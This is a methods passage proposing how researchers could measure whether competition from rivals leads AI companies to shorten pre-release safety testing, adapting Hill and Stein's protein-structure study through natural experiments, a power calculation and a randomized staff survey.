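AI companies could supply the four things that a study like Hill and Stein's needs: separate projects that can be compared, a measure of how much competition each one faced, a forecast of its importance made in advance, and an objective measure of how well the scientists did the work.

| What Hill and Stein used | What AI companies could supply |
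|---|---|
| Individual protein structures | Individual releases, including small updates |
| Whether another team was working on the same protein | When managers expected the nearest rival to launch, recorded at the time |
| Predicted citations | The revenue that the company forecast before testing began |
| Precision and fit to the experimental data | The planned tests that staff finished, and the serious problems that came to light after launch |

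Managers' beliefs about a rival matter more than the rival's real plans, because managers can only react to what they believe. The revenue forecast has to predate the tests, since a bad result might lower it.

Researchers could look at models that were already in their final tests when a rival made a surprise announcement, and check whether the company finished fewer of the planned tests than it did for similar models with no such interruption. This would be a fair comparison because a company does not choose when a rival surprises it. Comparing busy periods with quiet ones would be less fair, because companies may launch their most capable models when competition is strongest, and those models need more testing anyway.

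The main difficulty is the small number of releases. Suppose that five companies make a total of 30 releases a year, that half of these follow a surprise from a rival, and that testing periods typically vary by about six days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-day cut in testing, researchers would need about 63 releases that follow a surprise and 63 that don't, which would take around four years. Counting individual tests instead of whole releases would shorten this time, but not in proportion to the number of tests, because a manager in a hurry may drop several at once.

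A survey like Hill and Stein's could produce an answer within weeks. Researchers would describe the same unfinished model to safety staff and managers at several companies, and tell a random half of them that a rival will launch next week. Each person would say which tests they would insist on and how long they would wait before release. The companies would not have to reveal real launch plans. People might describe themselves as more careful than they are, but each person would see only one version of the scenario, so a difference between the two groups would still be informative.
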